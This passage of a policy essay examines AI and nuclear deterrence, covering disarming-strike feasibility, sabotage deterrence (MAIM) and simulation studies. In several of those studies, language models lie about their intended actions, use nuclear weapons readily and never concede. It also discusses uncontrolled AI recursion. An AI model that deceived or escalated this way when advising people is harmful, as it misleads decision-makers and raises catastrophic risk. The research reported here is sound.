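A country can answer an AI-enabled attack without using AI. It can impose sanctions, expel diplomats, sink a ship or, in an extreme case, use nuclear weapons. An attack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks in winter would give the victim strong reasons to find the culprit and hit back hard, so p and C both rise with the damage. Deterrence by punishment should therefore work best against the worst attacks, which are the ones people who fear falling behind usually describe. It works poorly against theft, spying and harassment, and against criminals, who have no cities or armies to threaten.

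The record of cyber conflict supports this. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter hostile hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular circumstances. She expects the same of AI. A threat to retaliate for one defined act, such as using AI agents to attack hospitals, is easier to make clear than a threat against "military AI". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda concerned with protecting American AI companies, recommends announcing red lines publicly while keeping response options and intelligence sources secret. It also says that such threats must stay credible when attribution is in dispute. This is the difficult part, because a government that retaliates on weak evidence may hit the wrong country, and one that waits for proof may never retaliate.

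Deterrence by denial avoids that problem because it works without identifying the attacker. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) cites experts who think established security controls can largely contain hacking by AI agents. That is plausible for organisations that apply the controls, but many never have. Much of the work falls to private companies, which own most of the networks. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, says governments need to work with them to contain AI-powered threats, and that the United States is only starting to define how. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the European Union to monitor AI agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models. If attackers work at machine speed, defences that wait for a person to read an alert will often respond too late.

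Conventional forces can also deter by denial, and AI can make them stronger. Guidance software appears to give Ukraine several times as many hits from the same number of drones, and an invader who expected this would have good reason to doubt he could win. The software doesn't require a frontier laboratory, so a country that trails in AI can still use it to make itself harder to conquer.

AI is less useful for making threats. To deter an opponent, a government has to show what it can do, but demonstrating a cyber weapon reveals which flaw the opponent should repair. Lonergan also sees a danger in speed and autonomy. A fast, automatic response makes a threat more believable because nobody can lose their nerve. But if nobody can stop the response once it starts, the opponent can't be sure that backing down will protect it, so it has less reason to do so.

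### Language models in simulated crises

Deterrence also depends on leaders interpreting each other's threats correctly, which is already difficult. In Russian military doctrine, "strategic deterrence" covers a mix of measures that can include force, so Western governments may see an attack where Moscow intends a warning. Zatsepina worries that AI systems built on one country's assumptions will misread another's signals faster and more confidently than people do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models could still shape the advice leaders receive.

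In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models chose an action at the same time, from options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced its intended action, and could lie. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

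At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model threatened strikes on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated a lower-level choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

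Nuclear threats mostly failed, with the opponent de-escalating after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The scenarios also differed in their stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, reports results that look much less escalatory. The researchers turned 151 short scenarios written by experts into 9,514 questions by varying the country and the wording, then asked each of eight models every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening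 or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A game in Payne's study had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the difference is probably because each side in the games reacted to the other and had something to win.

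The answers also varied between runs. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since real states have different nuclear policies.

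*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) told nine models to advise the only nuclear-armed country in a board game, on its last turn, with victory guaranteed if it launched. Because no one could retaliate, deterrence gave the models no reason to hold back, and GPT-5.2 and three others launched almost every time. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless its side was losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of evenly balanced games when the prompt was in English and in 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. The answers in Japanese often mentioned morality, although the prompts never did.

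These experiments cannot show how a president would act, or even how today's models would, since newer models have replaced most of those tested. The simulated decisions had no real consequences, and some experiments used prompts that pushed the models to win. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis and found the models more aggressive.

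The experiments show that a model's advice about nuclear weapons can change with a deadline, the language of the prompt or a second attempt. A leader who asked once and got a confident answer would not know this. MAD depends on each side predicting how the other will respond to a threat, and a leader who relied on such variable advice would be harder to predict.

### Why the failure of MAD does not require a race

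MAD has never applied to biological weapons, which are slow, hard to trace and hard to aim. The United States still gave up its own in 1969 and relied on other threats. A country can therefore have no good reason to build a technology even when MAD doesn't apply to it. An argument for racing must also show that whoever gets advanced AI first could do something to other countries that only comparable AI, and no existing weapon, defence or alliance, would prevent.

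The finance scholar David Tan makes this premise explicit with a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The paper shares the term "suicide region" and much of its argument with the Lowy article, so the two should probably not count as independent support. In a simplified version of the model, V is the winner's prize, S is what the loser keeps, D is the damage from a catastrophe that hits both sides equally, and π is the probability that deploying AGI causes one.

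- Deploying first is worth (1 − π)V − πD.
- Coming second is worth (1 − π)S − πD.

The difference in value between deploying first and coming second is (1 − π)(V − S). D cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does not discourage the race. With invented values of 100 for V, 0 for S, 1,000 for D and 50 per cent for π, deploying first is worth −450 and coming second is worth −500. A government would deploy a system that it expected to do great harm, because it expected even more harm from waiting. Under MAD, by contrast, a government that waits can expect to survive.

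The result depends on three assumptions. Tan sets S at about zero, meaning that the loser keeps almost nothing. If the loser instead kept 90, because it still had nuclear weapons and could download strong models, deploying first would be better by only 5, and a modest penalty for rushing would outweigh that. The result also depends on the rival deploying anyway. If the rival would wait too, waiting is worth 0, far better than −450. Finally, D cancels out only if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first. If a rival without competition would work more carefully and cut the risk to 30 per cent, coming second would be worth −300, so yielding would be better.

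Tan discusses a competing model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can cooperate stably if the danger from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the period before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration as given. Which model applies therefore depends largely on whether governments can still influence each other's choices. One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize, which raises S.

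The evidence so far suggests that S is well above zero for generative AI. China trails by six or seven months and remains a nuclear power with one of the world's strongest AI industries. For AGI or superintelligence, S could be much lower, and a government that believed it was near zero would have a serious argument for not falling behind. But racing would also be dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI raises the risk of military escalation. The argument for not falling behind would also apply only to a country with some chance of winning or drawing level. If the winner takes everything, Poland or Brazil would end up with nothing whether or not it raced, and would do better to spend the money on its defences and alliances.

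## Could an AI lead cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent?

If a nuclear power lost an AI race, its ability to protect its interests would depend mostly on whether it could still retaliate after an attack. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States still cannot make Russia give up anything it would risk a nuclear war to keep. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment used this example in a 2026 80,000 Hours interview alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. If an AI lead let the United States destroy or block Russia's nuclear forces, that limit on American power would disappear.

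*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) considers both the case where AGI undermines nuclear deterrence and the case where it doesn't. If deterrence survives, the country that loses the AGI race keeps its territory but loses influence. Nuclear threats are believable only over vital interests, which is why the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A rival with AGI could therefore expect to win wars in third countries, and might start more of them. The United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries that rely on American protection and have no nuclear weapons would have the most to lose.

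Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could break nuclear deterrence. If it did, the state that owned the AGI might soon be the only one able to use nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation, and it could demand tribute or annex territory. They think this would endanger every state, including the one leading in AI, because nuclear powers that saw their deterrent fading would take dangerous steps to save it.

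### How thorough a disarming strike must be

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. Russia had a stockpile of about 4,400 warheads and China about 620. Figures in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, which draws on the same research, put the American stockpile at about 3,700. North Korea may have about 60 warheads, according to DW.

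An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation must stop nearly every usable weapon at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker destroys each one with probability r, independently of the others. On average 100 × (1 − r) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is r¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
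|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 5 | about 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | about 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | about 90 per cent |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of about 100 launchers, the attacker must destroy each one with about 99.9 per cent probability. The other country can make this harder by building more launchers. If it has 200, an attacker that destroys each with 99 per cent probability has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all.

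In a real attack, the launchers' chances of survival would be linked. Suppose the whole attack depends on one tracking system that finds every launcher 95 per cent of the time and otherwise finds none. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 95 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent of the time all 100 are left to retaliate. Parking launchers close together also helps the attacker, because one warhead can destroy several. But the first explosions alert crews elsewhere, who can scatter or fire, so later targets become harder to destroy.

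The attacker must also estimate r without a rehearsal. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. A very capable AI might estimate a 99 per cent chance of success, but it would be relying on simulations and on guesses about what the enemy had hidden. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on that estimate.

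Specialists disagree about whether a nearly complete strike is worth anything. Most academic theorists of MAD think it is not, because destroying 90 per cent of China's warheads would leave about 62, enough to devastate the largest American cities. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy who knows this will take American threats more seriously. If they are right, each improvement in AI gives the leader some extra leverage, whereas on the first view a lead changes little until it makes a disarming strike almost perfect.

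### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. AI could pick faint engine noise out of sonar recordings and combine it with magnetic readings and satellite images.

False alarms make it much harder to find submarines. Suppose ten are hiding in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, which a navy divides into 100,000 patches. Its detector picks up a submarine 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty patches. The navy would get about nine correct detections and 1,000 false alarms. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, only about ten would remain. But the navy would still miss one submarine, and the others would have moved by the time anyone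 checked.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that software cannot eliminate the trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, which gets worse as submarines become quieter and the sea noisier. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. American ones can hide in the open Atlantic or Pacific. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear, so they stay near home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Stefanick thinks new underwater sensors and drones will help the defender more, because they are easier to install and maintain in home waters than off an enemy's coast.

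Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, which examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Some Chinese researchers are less confident. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports on a Chinese defence industry study that produced that figure. Even if the figure were right, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, assuming their chances were independent. China is also investing in underwater drones and in an ocean-monitoring initiative called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that public information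 about these efforts is limited, so any conclusion about them is tentative.

Submarines have become easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Still, a navy that adapts slowly can leave its submarines exposed for years.

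### Mobile launchers

Russia and China both use mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Crews hide the trucks under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and move them at night or in bad weather. During the 1991 Gulf War, allied aircraft flew some 2,400 sorties over western Iraq to hunt for Scud missile launchers, with minimal success, according to the Atlantic Council (2017).

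Sensors have improved greatly since then, and AI already sorts their images well. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares a French imaging satellite from the 1980s, which cost $200 million, with a modern one that costs under $5 million and takes pictures 20 times as sharp. The company Planet has 21 of these modern satellites, which can photograph a given place about six times a day, and it plans to raise this to 30. Even then, the average gap between pictures would be 48 minutes, long enough for a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour to travel 32 kilometres.

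Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud, so a large enough fleet might watch mobile launchers almost continuously. MacDonald (2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled such a system. It found that the system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Cheaper satellites and rockets could lower that cost, but dummy trucks and netting over roads would still work, and neither requires an AI industry. Driving launchers faster would also help, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could reach between sightings.

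The bigger weakness is that in peacetime most mobile launchers sit in known garrisons. The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore considers a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible kind. China looks more exposed than Russia because it keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda think at most 34 warheads were deployed in January 2026. But China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, by an American estimate, and is developing an early-warning system, so this weakness may not last.

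### Missile defence

If a first strike misses some weapons, the attacker could try to shoot down the missiles fired in reply. A land-based missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, at about 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors designed for such missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target.

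That could be enough against a few simple missiles. Suppose five survive the first strike, each with one warhead. If the defence fires eight interceptors at each and their failures are independent, it has about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five. If each missile also releases ten decoys that the defence cannot tell from warheads, the defence has 44 interceptors for 55 objects. If it fires one interceptor at each of 44 objects chosen at random, its chance of stopping all five warheads is under 2 per cent.

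AI might get better at spotting decoys, but it would need good data on them, and rivals have strong reason to hide or falsify that data. Space-based interceptors could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases any decoys. But they circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from any given launch site to help. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

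Even imperfect defences can help an attacker. If a first strike destroys each of 100 launchers with 95 per cent probability, and the defence stops 90 per cent of the missiles that survivors fire, each launcher has a 0.5 per cent chance of landing a hit. The chance that no missile gets through is about 61 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent without a defence. But a country can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

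### Command systems

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the forces, which is where the hacking skills of language models matter most directly. The American command network has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and communications links, and outsiders cannot know how many have serious flaws.

An attacker would have to disable enough of a rival's nuclear command networks at the same moment. Nuclear states run duplicate networks on different software and frequencies, and some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. The attacker would need to stay inside these networks undetected for a long time, and could not test its software against the real target. If the other side did notice, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

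Even a successful cyberattack would probably only give the attacker time to destroy the weapons themselves. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks attackers are unlikely to hack warning systems outright but might delay or confuse them. Some countries have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national command. Fearon suggests separating nuclear networks more strictly from outside networks and using printed random codes, which a more powerful computer could not guess.

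### Counterforce before AI, and after

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), before the current AI boom, that deterrence was already getting weaker. Countries protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, as in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening and better sensors have undermined hiding. They call deterrence "neither automatic nor permanent" and want the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals.

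Silos are probably vulnerable to accurate missiles. A silo's location is known, so its weapons survive mainly if leaders fire them before the attack lands. Concealment has remained more effective, as the submarine studies show. Silos also began to grow more vulnerable long before generative AI, so a lead in chatbots is not the main cause. A secret American study in 1983 suggested that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, which suggests that a partial advantage does not by itself lead to war.

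Pimpale lists six things that a disarming strike must achieve, including finding submarines and stopping surviving missiles, and argues that cost has been a bigger obstacle than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage reverses. He estimates that AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and that a country with a sufficient lead could then prepare a disarming strike in two to five years. His plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in space, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each and $10 billion at $100,000 each.

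Pimpale's evidence for the price cut is weaker than his logic. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, he found that production made up 51 per cent of spending at one and 31 per cent at the other. Research and administration made up the rest. If AI made research and administration free, a rocket would be only two or three times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 80 per cent at the first company and two-thirds at the second. That may be possible, since engineering work also accounts for much of the price of parts. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, devices that satellites use to find their orientation, which can cost over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

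The lead would also have to last. If China trails by seven months and the leader needs at least two years to build these systems, China would spend at least the last 17 months with AI as good as the leader had at the start. China could use that AI to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper. Pimpale agrees that smaller leads make a disarming strike harder, but expects one country to pull ahead as AI speeds up its own development. The follower could then know what to build but be unable to build it in time.

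The leader would also have to choose between secrecy and coercion. If it hides its preparations, it can't use them to make threats, so it gains nothing unless it starts a nuclear war. If it reveals them, the other side might give in without fighting, but would also learn what it needs to counter. A hundred thousand interceptors would be hard to hide, but better analysis of intelligence the leader already collects would be nearly invisible, so Winter-Levy considers such analysis a more worrying source of sudden advantage.

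Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably hold, though they treat very fast AI progress as a real exception. Fearon is more confident. He accepts that AI could weaken particular forces but thinks their owners will have many ways to restore them, even if they lack AGI. He notes that North Korea is quite secure against invasion despite having a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population. He argues that the stronger side usually won wars between great powers before nuclear weapons, but that a conflict between them is now more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win.

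The evidence favours Winter-Levy and Lalwani for the next several years. It is much less conclusive for the mid-2030s, because studies of today's sensors cannot rule out new ones that AI might invent. The danger differs between countries. China has its own AI industry and could use it to respond. Russia has a far larger arsenal but little AI of its own, and Britain's deterrent depends entirely on submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal protects a country without an AI industry only temporarily. That could be true in a very long race, but nuclear weapons have protected North Korea's government even though the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is roughly a thousand times larger.

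### Why belief alone is dangerous

Governments would react to the prospect of a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to the development of weapons such as Poseidon. The existing American interceptors could have stopped at most a small part of Russia's arsenal, but Russia was reacting to what the defence might become.

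AI could cause the same reaction on a larger scale. A government that fears for its arsenal can build more warheads, scatter its launchers, let more officers authorise a launch, and prepare to fire as soon as sensors report an attack (launch on warning). These steps make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but several make accidental war more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and an officer with authority to launch can mistake a broken radio link for the destruction of the capital. Goldstein and Salib worry that more countries might adopt automatic systems like Perimeter.

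A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how decision time affects the risk of accidental nuclear war. Suppose a country's warning system produces one serious false alarm every five years, and its leaders would launch by mistake in 1 per cent of those alarms. The risk is then 0.2 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent over 30 years. If less time to decide raised the chance of a mistake to 5 per cent, the risk would be 1 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over 30 years. A country that cut its decision time to reduce the risk of a disarming strike could therefore end up less safe.

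Most nuclear states have promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions, but that does not solve this problem, because those humans may have only minutes to decide. Kristensen and Korda believe that nuclear forces now use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it.

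Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely, but he worries about a crisis in which two governments each suspect the other is about to strike. The one with more vulnerable weapons may be tempted to fire first, which gives its rival a reason to strike even sooner. This could happen even if the AI were less capable than either government believed. A frightened government might also try to sabotage the AI project that gave its rival the lead.

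A country worried about a rival's AI lead has safer ways to protect its deterrent. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing a few large warning and communications satellites with many small ones, so that an attacker could not blind or silence a country by destroying a handful. Lalwani recommends searching nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, keeping lines of communication open, and being careful with public claims that the first country to build advanced AI will have a wonder weapon. Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The official declarations on deployed forces ended with it, so each side now has less information for judging whether its fears are justified.

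## Could states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

A government that feared a rival's AI lead could attack the rival's AI project instead of building more warheads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that the threat of such attacks could deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it would have little reason to try. Dan Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang built Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

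### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If that state kept control of its system, its rivals would be at its mercy. If it lost control, the system might threaten every country, including the one that built it. Because rivals would be in danger either way, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act before the project succeeds.

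They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from present-day research, in which AI assists people. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, and a rival that had tolerated trailing might no longer do so.

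The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. A state might begin with covert sabotage that spoils a training run, move to overt cyberattacks, then attack data centres physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side time to back down and shows that the threat is serious.

Hendrycks and Khoja think no country could protect a frontier project from sabotage at present. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A laboratory could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money from its research, and it would fall behind competitors that accepted the risk.

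Several measures are meant to keep the standoff stable. States would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would not harden these data centres, because a rival could take a buried one as a sign that its owner was preparing to race. Eventually they would let each other verify what their data centres were doing, perhaps with help from AI.

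The paper predicts that MAIM is already the default, because states can spy on and sabotage AI projects and would have a strong motive to do so. It also recommends that states keep their projects vulnerable and manage the danger together. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell which of these claims the paper was making, and a commenter defending the paper under their article conceded that it could have been clearer. Either claim could be true without the other. Governments might sabotage each other's projects and start a war by doing so, or MAIM might be the safest arrangement available without any government adopting it.

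### How it differs from mutually assured destruction

Under MAD, each side may build as many warheads as it likes and faces retaliation only if it fires them, whereas under MAIM a state can be attacked for building the AI itself. The threatened damage is also smaller, at least at the lower levels of escalation, where a country would lose an AI project but not its cities. Carrying out the threat under MAIM also means attacking first, rather than responding to an attack as under MAD.

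Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence because it would make striking first a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence and say critics should stop judging it by the same standards. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that it would only have to work for the few years states might need to agree on something more reliable, not for decades.

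Iran is a worrying precedent because pre-emption against a weaker country escalated. Five months after Hendrycks and Khoja made the comparison, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so we can learn little from its case about attacking a country that has them.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states would know this. Spies and satellites are good at counting chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which leave no such trace. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, and a breakthrough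 might come faster than analysts could interpret it. Spying good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal its technology, so the rival might treat monitoring as attempted theft.

Mistakes are dangerous in both directions. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and Washington taking it for a sprint to superintelligence. Suppose the chance that a rival really is starting a recursion in a given year is 5 per cent. An intelligence service would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

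0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so about two alarms in three would be false. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be correct. The numbers are invented, but whenever the feared event is rare, a fairly good warning system will mostly give false warnings.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come with superintelligence itself. They argue that governments would watch each other nervously even if no one had written about MAIM, and that inspections would at least give them better information. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a weaker defence of MAIM, because a government that had promised to attack on seeing certain signs would be under more pressure to act on a false alarm than one that had made no such promise.

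The inspections are also hard to obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unconnected with AI, but that would be a much more aggressive policy. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and bring in inspections later. That could work while laboratories remain easy to spy on, though a rival that noticed the spying would have a reason to improve its security before inspections began.

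### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research by themselves, which has the advantage that few people would call it harmless. Abecassis thinks that line comes too late. Some researchers expect such a recursion to take days or weeks, too little time for a government to detect it, argue about it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, superintelligence comes months to years after a recursion starts.

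Even a slow recursion may have no clear beginning. A laboratory could let AI do a little more of its research each month, without any one step seeming to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A developer also cannot easily stay away from a red line on recursion, because a model that writes better software is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities before they train it, as the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview showed. A foreign government would have to predict them from a distance.

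Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive an attack would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. Vague threats may deter attacks, but rivals may also have left the grid alone because attacking it outside a war would gain them very little.

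Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy to make the opposite point. If China expects that a damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear reply, it may be afraid to sabotage an American data centre. So the best example of vague threats working is also a reason to think that China would not carry out MAIM's threats. China's fear would depend largely on whether it expected Washington to treat a data centre like a power station or like an office building.

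Abecassis wants red lines that are much earlier and easier to monitor, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Satellites can detect both, and destroying or blocking them would set a project back much further. But such a rule would also cover the data centres that run chatbots and hospital software, so governments would accept it only if they were already very frightened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he has since written with Scher and colleagues, instead proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development but leave today's safe uses alone.

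### Would sabotage be enough?

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. They can also move a project to another site and rebuild damaged buildings. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis adds some evidence from two tabletop exercises, in which teams playing the American and Chinese governments often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but he had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped one. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game risk nothing.

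Whether a delay is enough depends on how big the lead is. If sabotage delayed American laboratories by six months while Chinese ones kept working, today's gap would almost disappear, and so would the danger of an American monopoly. If each side delayed the other equally, both would reach superintelligence later and the gap would stay the same. Delaying the leader therefore helps a follower catch up, but does little for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. A follower could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model, without damaging anything.

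Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who made an early critique of MAIM for RAND, raise a deeper difficulty. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that carries on and suffers sabotage also loses the project, so it may as well carry on. An equation from Tan shows how certain the sabotage would have to be. He uses it for a nuclear first strike, but it fits a race to superintelligence just as well. Racing pays when

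πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

where π is the probability that the project succeeds before sabotage stops it, V is the value of winning, D is any further punishment that comes with the sabotage, and I is the cost of the project. Suppose V is 1,000 and I is 10. If sabotage destroys the project and nothing else, D is zero, and racing pays whenever π is above 1 per cent. Rivals would have to be more than 99 per cent certain of stopping the project to make it a bad bet. If they could stop it only 90 per cent of the time, they would need to add a punishment of more than 100.

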